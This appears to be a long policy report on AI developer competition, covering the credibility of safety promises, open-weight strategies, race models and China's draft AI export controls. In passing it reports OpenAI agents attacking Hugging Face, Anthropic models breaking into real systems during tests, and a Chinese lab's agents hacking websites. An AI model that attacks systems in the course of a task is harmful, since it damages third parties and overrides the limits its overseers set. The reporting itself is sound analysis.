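Among the followers, Meta has the strongest claim to have made a sacrifice comparable to the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its reported delay of several months would be longer than any of OpenAI's training pauses. But the evidence comes from Zuckerberg, who mentioned the delay while arguing that the industry did not need a coordinated slowdown. Meta also had the best safety grade of the followers and was one of the closest to the leaders, so its delay is weak evidence of how companies further behind would act. Google DeepMind, although a leader, does not appear to have announced a similar pause.

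xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit, and no comparable delay by Mistral or a Chinese developer has become public. Chinese developers did begin to reduce their models' hacking abilities in the autumn of 2026, which may have made those models less useful to some customers. Followers may also have delayed models without announcing it. Outsiders would struggle to recognise such a delay, because a model from a company that is behind may be late simply because it is not yet good enough to compete.

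## How much should a stated commitment count as evidence?

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its written obligation to pause, but it still delayed a training run in November. xAI set itself a numerical limit and, a week later, released a model that exceeded it. In both cases, what the company said was a poor guide to what it did next. Economists and political scientists have studied when statements are a better guide and which actions are more informative.

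### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, does not bind the speaker and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who knows her own ability and could get either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

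An AI developer's promise to delay dangerous releases is limited evidence that it is careful. Customers, employees and regulators prefer a company they think is careful, so a careless company also has a reason to make the promise.

The developer and the public still share some interests, since neither wants a catastrophe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can convey rough but not exact information. The speaker would be tempted to exaggerate a precise claim slightly, but moving up a whole category might overstate things more than the speaker wants. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the listener can learn. A developer's warning that its model is dangerous may therefore be some evidence of danger, but a precise estimate of the risk deserves little extra trust if nobody can check it.

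The weight of a promise also depends on whether the speaker would want to keep it. Farrell and Rabin imagine two competing firms, one of which offers to cut its output if the other does too. If each would punish the other for cheating, both may do best by keeping the deal, so the offer could be sincere. But a firm that planned to cheat would make the same offer, because it would profit from its rival's lower output.

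Calls for pacing are also weak evidence of a laboratory's intentions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can both be better off pacing, so a laboratory that proposes it may mean it. But a laboratory that intended to keep racing would also like its rivals to slow down. Such offers can still help firms coordinate. Farrell and Rabin point out that competition law discourages rivals from talking about prices, and that experiments generally support the suspicion that such talk helps them coordinate.

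### Costly signals

Some actions are more informative than statements because a developer that did not mean what it said would lose too much by taking them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for political leaders to show that they are serious. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or they can tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. The economist Thomas Schelling had proposed tying hands in the 1950s (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

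*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two kinds of costly signal to the earlier two, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building facilities to test models |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test models |
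| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Verifying its systems year after year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investing in models that people can interpret |

The computing power that OpenAI now uses to monitor its models is an instalment cost, meaning one that is borne over time. Quek warns that a plan to bear such costs in the future may need other backing, because the developer could stop.

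Even a large sacrifice is not convincing evidence that a developer is careful if careless developers would make it too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a state that may soon gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to convince its rivals that it will not attack them. An aggressive state would gladly make sacrifices to look peaceful, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is strong. Similarly, a careless laboratory might fund a large safety team if this kept regulators away.

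Researchers disagree about how often people bluff with costly signals. In Fearon's model, leaders never do. But Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) found that bluffing is possible when one action, such as mobilising troops, both uses up resources immediately and makes backing down less attractive later.

Small costs may also add little credibility. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low. The other three kinds of cost did not improve credibility when low, but improved it greatly when high. If people judge AI companies the same way, a short policy document will do little for a company's credibility, but a long delay could do a lot.

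### How far a promise should change an observer's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how words and actions differ as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is careful, meaning that it would delay a profitable release if safety required it. Any other developer is careless. Suppose also that 90% of careful developers say they would delay, but so do 70% of careless ones.

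Out of 100 developers, 27 of the 30 careful ones and 49 of the 70 careless ones make the statement. A developer who makes it therefore has a 27 in 76 chance of being careful, or about 36%. The statement raises the observer's estimate by only about six percentage points, because most careless developers make it too.

Now suppose that 40% of careful developers and 5% of careless ones do something costly, such as holding back a finished model for months.

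| What the observer sees | Careful developers | Careless developers | Chance that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| The statement | 27 | 49 | 36% |
| No statement | 3 | 21 | 12.5% |
| The costly act | 12 | 3.5 | 77% |
| No costly act | 18 | 66.5 | 21% |
| The statement and the costly act | 10.8 | 2.45 | 82% |

The costly act alone raises the estimate from 30% to 77%, and adding the statement raises it only to 82%. The 82% figure assumes that, within each group, developers who make the statement are just as likely as the others to perform the act.

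In this example, silence changes the estimate more than a stated commitment does. Nearly every careful developer states a commitment, so one that says nothing is probably careless. This would not be true if something else kept careful developers quiet.

The result for the costly act depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of careless developers would delay a model. If 20% would, perhaps because they had to repair their systems after an accident, the act would raise the estimate only to 46%. This is why OpenAI's pauses after its agents attacked Hugging Face are weaker evidence of general caution than similar pauses without an accident would have been.

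People can also disagree after seeing the same act because they started with different opinions. With the original 5%, a sceptic who began at 10% would end up at 47%, compared with 77% for someone who began at 30%.

### Five tests for a promise

Few people can quantify how much evidence a real promise provides, but they can ask whether it is specific, whether it requires the company to give something up, whether outsiders can check it, whether the company has kept past promises, and whether it applies regardless of what rivals do.

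Specific commitments are more useful as evidence mainly because others can see when a company has broken them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of safety frameworks. In these, a company commits to a particular response if a model reaches a set capability threshold. A promise to act "responsibly" has no such trigger, which makes it harder to tell whether the company has kept it.

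It matters whether a commitment depends on what rivals do because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues, a laboratory that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to follow. But making a commitment conditional on rivals' behavior is not a sign of bad faith. A company that does so openly may be more honest than a company that makes an absolute promise it cannot keep.

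The table applies the tests to two promises. Anthropic, a leader, promised to admit outside evaluators, and Z.ai, a follower, promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025.

| Test | Anthropic: admit evaluators | Z.ai: publish a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Mostly, but Anthropic chooses the evaluators | Yes, with a deadline and required contents |
| Costly? | Yes, since evaluators may publish embarrassing findings | Not to write, though following it could be |
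| Checkable? | Largely, through what the evaluators publish | Yes, anyone can look for the document |
| Backed by a record? | Mixed: it began to keep this promise within five weeks but had dropped its promise to stop | Poor: there was still no framework in June 2026 |
| Independent of rivals? | Yes | Yes |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessors had. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined cuts, which METR can question in public. Evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR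 per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

This promise is a good signal because a company with something to hide would find it harder to make. Anthropic does seem to have found it hard to make. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But not every evaluator is as free to publish as METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval. If Anthropic later relied mainly on evaluators who need its approval to publish, the promise would be much weaker evidence.

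Z.ai broke a promise that was specific and easy to check. Failures to keep such promises are easier to see, though the promises aren't necessarily easier to keep. Breaking a promise that would have been easy to keep is also a worse sign than breaking a difficult one, and Z.ai could have published a framework without falling far behind its competitors. This is a good reason to doubt the company's other promises, but it does not show that Z.ai did no safety work.

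Both leaders and followers signed the White House accord, which covers independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A signature is therefore little evidence of which companies are more careful. What each company now lets evaluators see and publish will be better evidence.

### Promises a follower has not had to keep

A developer that is behind may say that it would be careful if it were in front, but nobody can test this until it leads. Some promises do not apply until then either. Wang and colleagues note that the White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Meta signed them, but they would not have covered a Meta model that trailed the best.

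Patell and Guest give two reasons why a state might not keep its promises after becoming much more powerful. First, its behaviour while others can restrain it is weak evidence of what it would do once they cannot. Second, its leaders or their aims may change. Both reasons could also apply to leading companies if they pull much further ahead.

It would be unfair to treat the lack of a test as evidence against a follower, because a company that races while it is behind might still slow down once it led, as the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model would. Even before it leads, it can give better evidence, for instance by publishing test results, giving evaluators access or meeting its own deadlines.

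### Reading Chinese developers

Political limits make it harder to interpret what Chinese developers and scientists say. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article, explains that shrewd experts avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines and sometimes repeat a message officials have told them to promote. But they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled.

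A careful Chinese developer may therefore stay silent for political reasons. If only 50% of careful developers and 45% of careless ones make the statement in the invented example, silence lowers the estimate from 30% to 28%, rather than to 12.5%.

Politics could explain a company's silence about a sensitive subject, but probably not the absence of any safety results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A company would usually want to prove that its model had passed a safety test if it could, so its silence would suggest that it had no good result to show.

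Reassurance from Chinese companies is also hard to judge. In May 2026, a group of foreign AI experts and writers visited DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and others. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that the hosts did their best to make a good impression, and that formal meetings left little room for sensitive questions. An anonymous source told The Beijing News that the visit was a chance to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. When the newsletter's author asked a Chinese policy expert whether they worried about open-source AI, the expert paused briefly, which may have meant doubt, caution or nothing, then said no and gave a reason that resembled the official position.

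Answers that make a company look worse are easier to believe. Technicians at Moonshot told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated" and that the company had too little computing power to need to study the dangers of superintelligence. A company trying to reassure foreigners is unlikely to ask its staff to say this, so the technicians probably believe it. Their answers do not show what Moonshot's managers think or what they would do with more computing power.

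The visitors also heard about unpublished safety work. A developer at one company said its main difficulty was stopping its AI agents from hacking websites, and that the team had built an internal safety framework partly based on METR's work. Anyone grading the company on its public documents would have missed this.

Some foreigners suspect that Chinese talk about safety is insincere and meant to impress them. The newsletter article on Chinese scientists responds that most of the statements it cites were in Chinese, many in speeches to audiences in China, with no promotion in English. The article accepts that some experts may mainly want to look farsighted.

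A stated commitment is easier to judge when compared with the resources behind it. Zhou Bowen, who heads the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best safety research. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but his academy has produced little safety research. Neither man runs one of the commercial companies trying to catch up, whose spending on safety is harder to see.

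### Do leaders profit from talking about danger?

Leading companies might support regulation because it would burden their rivals. A rich company can afford expensive tests more easily than a small one. The economist George Stigler theorized that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his theory to AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai suggests that when Amodei lists the state laws Anthropic has supported, he is also showing investors that the company is ahead on compliance.

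Some evidence counts against this suspicion. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. People who oppose regulation may also have a commercial motive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that both companies and governments use the AI race to justify abandoning safety oversight.

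Since both sides have something to gain, it is more useful to ask whom a proposed rule would restrict. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei wants a government agency that can block dangerous models. Such an agency would probably examine the most capable models first, including Anthropic's own. His proposal to keep advanced chips from China would restrict Anthropic's rivals much more than Anthropic. That proposal may still be good policy, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept limits on itself.

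Another suspicion is that warnings work as advertising. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) reports one expert's claim that Anthropic's warnings are hype meant to help it corner the market. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) discusses "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that depends on exaggerated claims about a technology and helps spread them. For example, Amodei wrote in an essay about the dangers of AI that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", a warning that also shows customers how powerful the model is.

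But Anthropic gave up sales to act on that warning. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release the model to the public. The company gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers had similar models. The publicity may have made up for some of the lost sales, in which case the decision is weaker evidence than those losses alone would suggest.

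Talking about danger can also lead a government to restrict a company's models. The US Commerce Department restricted two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over security concerns and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *The Munition in Every Press Release*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that the department relied on Anthropic's own descriptions of its models. That is the commentator's interpretation, but a company that only wanted publicity would have to consider the risk of such restrictions.

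The warnings about hacking no longer depend on Anthropic's word. AISI found a jump in hacking ability in Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests. A company can exaggerate for commercial reasons and still be right that its model is dangerous. But tests of a model cannot show whether the company would hold back the next dangerous one if a rival were close behind.

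## Why do followers publish model weights while leaders keep them secret?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses little revenue if it has few paying customers, but a lot if it could have sold access to the model at a high price. This difference might explain why Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their best models while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not, even if all six value openness equally.

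### What a follower gains and gives up

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses why a company would give away research it has paid for. He was writing about code, algorithms and scientific findings, but most of his reasons also apply to weights.

One reason followers publish model weights is to recruit researchers. AI researchers like to show what they can do, and the most talented young ones have the most to gain from it, so they prefer employers that publish. A free model can also increase demand for something else the company sells. A cloud company could give away a model and charge for the computers that run it, just as a software firm may give away a program and charge for technical support.

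Openness also helps small developers more than large ones. If nobody shared anything, each developer would have to make every discovery itself, and Bostrom expects that a group twice as large as another would have more than twice the chance of winning. The larger group's chance would be only about twice as high if everyone built on the same published work.

*Meta's Llama*, a critical commentary in City AM, argues that Meta got several of these benefits from its open Llama models. Outside developers improved the models for free, and the models' popularity helped Meta hire engineers.

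A follower also needs people to notice and trust it. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that a free model can bring publicity to an obscure laboratory. Customers can download the model and run it on their own computers, so they don't have to send private data to a foreign company, and nobody can cut off their access to it. Z.ai released a large open model one day after Anthropic cut off international access to Fable 5.

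An example with invented numbers shows why publishing weights costs a leader more than a follower. Suppose a unit of work takes $2 of computing power, whichever model does it. The leader charges $10 per unit and sells 100 million units a year, while the follower charges $4 and sells 5 million. If either published its weights without restrictions, other companies could offer the same model and push its price down to about $2. The follower would lose $10 million a year in profit, and the leader $800 million. If publishing brought each company publicity and recruits worth $50 million a year, only the follower would gain by it.

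The follower's release would also hurt the leader. Customers who didn't need the best model could get a decent one for $2, so the leader would have to lower its prices or lose those customers.

But a follower that publishes its weights gives up money that it may need for its next model. The Strategist cites an April 2026 report by the newsletter ChinaTalk that some Chinese laboratories had begun keeping their newest weights private. ChinaTalk concluded that they could not afford to keep training expensive models and giving them away.

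A developer that publishes its model's weights can use the licence to protect some of its revenue. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which it published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. Running it on a pair of Apple's most powerful desktop computers takes up to a terabyte of memory, so many users will pay a hosting company instead. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit.

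### What a leader would lose

A leader that published its weights would lose some of its technical advantage as well as revenue. Rivals could study the weights, build on them, or train their own models on the published model's answers, which is called distillation. Meta seems to have benefited from other companies' openness. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* relays a Bloomberg report from December 2025 that Meta was using open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train a closed one.

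Rivals can also distil a closed model by sending it many questions and training their own models on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against this, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The developer can at least look for suspicious customers and block them, which it could not do if rivals had the weights.

Bostrom's main concern is what happens to safety when a leader loses its technical advantage. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, so the race becomes closer. A leader that needs six more months to make a finished system safe can take them if its lead is long enough. In a close race, waiting would let a less careful developer take the lead, so the delay might achieve nothing. The same applies to a safety measure that makes an AI much slower.

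Openness also increases the number of developers near the frontier, and one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If each developer had an independent 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance of at least one doing so would be 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

Supporters of openness worry more about concentrated power. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI's benefits. He is less convinced that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, partly because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw.

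Finally, a leader that published its weights could no longer withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. This matters more the more capable the model is. A follower has less reason to worry if existing open models can already do everything its model can.

### Does openness depend on position?

If a company's place in the race explained whether it publishes weights, it would stop publishing its best model as it caught up with the leaders, which is roughly what Meta did. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from February 2023, but Llama 4 Maverick scored only 18 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in April 2025. A year later, Muse Spark scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it was also Meta's first model without open weights.

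Those scores make the timing look neater than it was. Bloomberg's sources said in December 2025 that Meta wanted a closed model so that it could sell access directly, and that enthusiasm for openness inside the company had faded after Llama 4's disappointing performance. Meta was therefore planning to close its models while it was still far behind, and may have based that plan on the position it hoped to reach.

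Meta was also slow to sell access. At launch, only a few partners with a private preview could use Muse Spark outside Meta's own products. Fortune (2026) called the model even more proprietary than rivals' paid models.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave safety as another reason. He told Bloomberg that early in training the model had set off warnings about several dangers, particularly biological ones, according to ABP Live's *Meta's New AI Is Inside Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp*. This could be true even if Meta also wanted the revenue. A more capable model is usually both more valuable and more dangerous, so companies tend to have commercial and safety reasons for secrecy at the same time, and outsiders can hardly tell which mattered more.

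Meta then returned to publishing weights, though not those of its best models. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and that Zuckerberg wrote that American open models should be the best in the world. Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026) reports that on 12 October Meta announced two closed models, Muse Wonder and a more capable version, which Zuckerberg said brought the company "to the frontier". Three days later, Meta published Muse Spark Open.

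Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its new open model matched or beat similar models from leading Chinese developers. Meta was still catching up in the market for open models, where publicity and outside developers matter most. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because users can modify open weights.

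Comparing models may be more useful than comparing companies. Meta now sells its strongest models and publishes weaker ones, much as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss-120b.

#### The Chinese developers and xAI

Alibaba is a weaker example of the same pattern. In spring 2026 it kept Qwen-3.7 closed. The Strategist describes Alibaba as the only company to have quietly stepped back from publishing its flagship model. But Alibaba trailed the American leaders and was roughly level with Moonshot and Z.ai, so it had no lead to protect. It had also sold Qwen3-Max only as a service in 2025. Alibaba's wish for revenue explains its choice better than its rank does.

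Politics can also change whether a developer publishes its weights. In July, Alibaba said that the next version, Qwen-3.8, would be open. According to The Strategist, this was probably because President Xi Jinping had just called for openness in a speech.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, publishes some models but keeps its flagship image and video generators closed. This is consistent with companies publishing the models they have less reason to sell, but it does not show that ByteDance's position in the race determined which models it kept closed.

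Moonshot technicians told The Strategist in May that the research team favoured openness because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from a closed model. By September Moonshot ranked first in China but its main models were still open, so leading at home was apparently not enough to make it stop publishing.

xAI is the clearest counterexample. It trailed the three leaders but still kept its main models closed. It can offer them to users of the social network X, which Musk also controls, so it probably has less need of the attention that a free model attracts. Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance also have large businesses through which they can offer a model, while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek do not. But access to users cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta had billions of them when it published Llama.

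#### Leaders have not always been secretive

All three leaders keep their best models closed today, while some followers publish theirs and others don't. Being ahead therefore seems to be enough reason for a company to keep its weights secret, but companies that are behind need some further reason to publish. Three leaders are too few to be sure of this, especially since all three are American.

History also suggests that a developer's openness depends on more than its rank. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that most leading AI developers were quite open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and these companies published some of their code. Publishing was less risky for them than for today's leaders, because their research was further from products worth billions of dollars.

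*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how American, German and Soviet scientists published major findings on nuclear fission in ordinary journals. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, as a bomb came to look achievable. If AI follows the same course as nuclear physics, followers may also become more secretive as the technology grows more valuable, whether or not they catch up.

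### Capabilities kept inside the company

Leaders also keep some of their strongest capabilities from most customers, as Anthropic did when it gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Muse Wonder has Meta's strongest safeguards yet against misuse for hacking, according to the company, which says defenders can still use the model's hacking abilities.

A developer cannot make this distinction with an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. Restricted access therefore gives a leader a safety reason to keep its weights private. It also lets the leader earn money from a model it considers too dangerous to sell to everyone.

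A developer can restrict a model and still disclose what it can do. Rivals who could not use Mythos Preview could still learn roughly how capable it was from Anthropic's report. But the report appeared about two months after Anthropic began withholding the model, and until then rivals had no official account of its abilities.

In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics results from a model it had not released. Rivals learned from the results that OpenAI had a model with unusual mathematical ability, but the proofs do not show how good the model is at hacking or AI research, or how long OpenAI has had it.

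### What hidden capability does to a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether a race becomes safer when the competitors know each other's abilities. Their model resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race, but the competitors are two states and luck plays a part, so the state with the better performance (its capability minus its safety) does not always win. Its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × performance lead)),

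where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive the race is. With a performance lead of 0.2, the stronger state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 98% chance if m is 20.

States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little chance of catching up. But if they learn they are close, they cut their precautions, because a small gain in performance could decide the race.

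The second effect can be large when luck plays no part. Suppose each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3, and enmity is 0.9. The formulas then give a 13% risk of disaster if each state knows only its own capability, and 27% if each also knows the other's. A strong state can usually be careful when it doesn't know its rival's capability, but it has less room for caution if it learns that the rival is close behind.

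When luck matters more, publicity can make the race safer than secrecy does. In one of the paper's examples, this happens when m falls below 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. Close rivals that can see each other then realise that cutting safety would gain them little, so they restore their precautions faster than states that cannot see each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with four cases from the Cold War and after.

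| What states knew about each other | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities were private | Lower risk: South Africa's secret nuclear weapons | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities were public | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: states that accepted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, the launch of Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States sped up its programme and launched a satellite four months later.

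The researchers chose these cases to illustrate how the mechanisms could work, so the cases do not test the model. They do suggest that boasting without proof can be dangerous. If a laboratory hints at a powerful secret AI model, its rivals may assume the worst and hurry, even if the AI is less powerful than they fear.

The same paper also considers races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This is relevant to open weights because criminals can misuse a follower's model even if the follower never catches up. In the simplest version, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. If enmity is 0.5 and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, both states choose a safety level 25% lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is because each state's own precautions do less to reduce the danger.

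#### How long can a company hide its progress?

The states in that model choose their level of safety once, so neither can respond if the other breaks an agreement. AI companies can change course repeatedly, so it matters how long it takes rivals to see a new capability. Fudenberg and Koh extend their pacing model by assuming that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until the firm releases its model. They also assume that profits and danger depend only on released models.

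Suppose both firms are advancing at the speed of safety research, and each will race if it catches the other going faster. A firm that secretly speeds up can extend its lead until its rival finds out. If the firms' maximum speed is 1 and safety research moves at 0.5, a detection delay of 0.5 units of time gives the cheater a lead of 0.25. Its rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap while both move at full speed.

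The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the growth rates and speeds from the earlier example, where pacing was worth 0.40. It assumes a constant danger of 0.9 whenever the leading released model is beyond the safety limit.

| Delay before the rival notices | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
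| 1.00 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

The firms can keep to the safe pace if the delay is at most about 0.61. With a longer delay, each firm would do better by cheating, even knowing that its rival will eventually find out and race. The delay is not measured in calendar years, so the table does not show how many months of secrecy would be too many for real companies.

The delay before firms can observe each other matters only at intermediate levels of danger. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race no matter how short the delay is. If it is 1 or more, they can keep to the safe pace no matter how long the delay is, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

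Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work could shorten the delay. An evaluator could report how capable the newest internal model is and how quickly it is improving, without the company having to publish its weights or algorithms. Bostrom also favours letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a developer's plans, although he worries that publishing algorithms would make the race closer.

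Emery-Xu and colleagues' result is a reason for some caution, because if two companies were almost level and each expected a single breakthrough to decide the race, learning how close they were could make both less careful. Evaluators' reports are more likely to help if the companies have already agreed to slow down and can respond when one of them breaks the agreement. The reports would also have to reach rivals quickly, because findings published months later would leave much of the delay in place.

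## What is China starting to control as its models near the frontier?

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their main models largely for commercial reasons, but they can do so only while the Chinese government lets them. In October 2026, the government proposed requiring developers to get a licence before sending the core technology of the largest or most capable Chinese models abroad. It would grant the licence automatically for open-source releases, so the plan would give officials more power over open weights without, for now, stopping their publication.

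### From the July meetings to the October draft

President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI in a July 2026 speech. That month, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had led meetings with AI developers about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai reportedly attended. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, by the Stanford scholar Graham Webster, examines the report, which relied on three unnamed sources. The sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models, and that any limits might apply only to future ones. It was unclear whether or when the limits would take effect.

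Webster noted that the Chinese government already had the power to block open releases. Because it had not done so, he inferred that officials did not consider the security risks serious enough to justify it. He suggested watching for two signs of a change: developers that used to publish their best models keeping new ones closed, and open models coming with limits that the government had required.

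State media later described a longer process. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays an account by Yuyuan Tantian, an online outlet of state broadcaster CCTV. According to this account, officials began preparing new export rules in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry groups and leading companies. Two Beijing lawyers said that some AI thresholds had changed since a draft several months earlier, and that the published version reflected several of the companies' concerns. The July meetings were probably part of this consultation, which would have given developers months to prepare.

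The rules would extend China's technology export catalogue, a list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production. On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 more technologies in Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

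### What is already in force

The additions to the catalogue are still a draft. The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, describes them as proposed.

But one part of Announcement 48 took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that had begun but were not yet complete. A company must register if it:

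- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- lets someone abroad use technology that is in China, for example under a licence;
- comes under foreign ownership or control while it holds such technology; or
- does anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

The company has to report who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose, and how much the export is worth. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns against confusing this duty with a licence. Registering a technology does not mean that the government has restricted it, but a company must register even though the catalogue is still a draft.

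ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration duty. It thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. MOFCOM gave much the same reason when it told journalists that it wants to learn how much demand there is for these exports and to prevent potential risks (reprinted by ITHome in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026).

### Three tests for a large model

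Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests.

| Test | Which Chinese models met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation in training | Probably none; the largest estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
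| Capability among the world's top ten at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

ChinaTalk took the figures for the first two tests from Epoch AI. Besides the finished weights, the core technology includes key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it more efficiently. A company that publishes its weights usually keeps much of this private, so the licence would also apply to secrets that an open release does not reveal.

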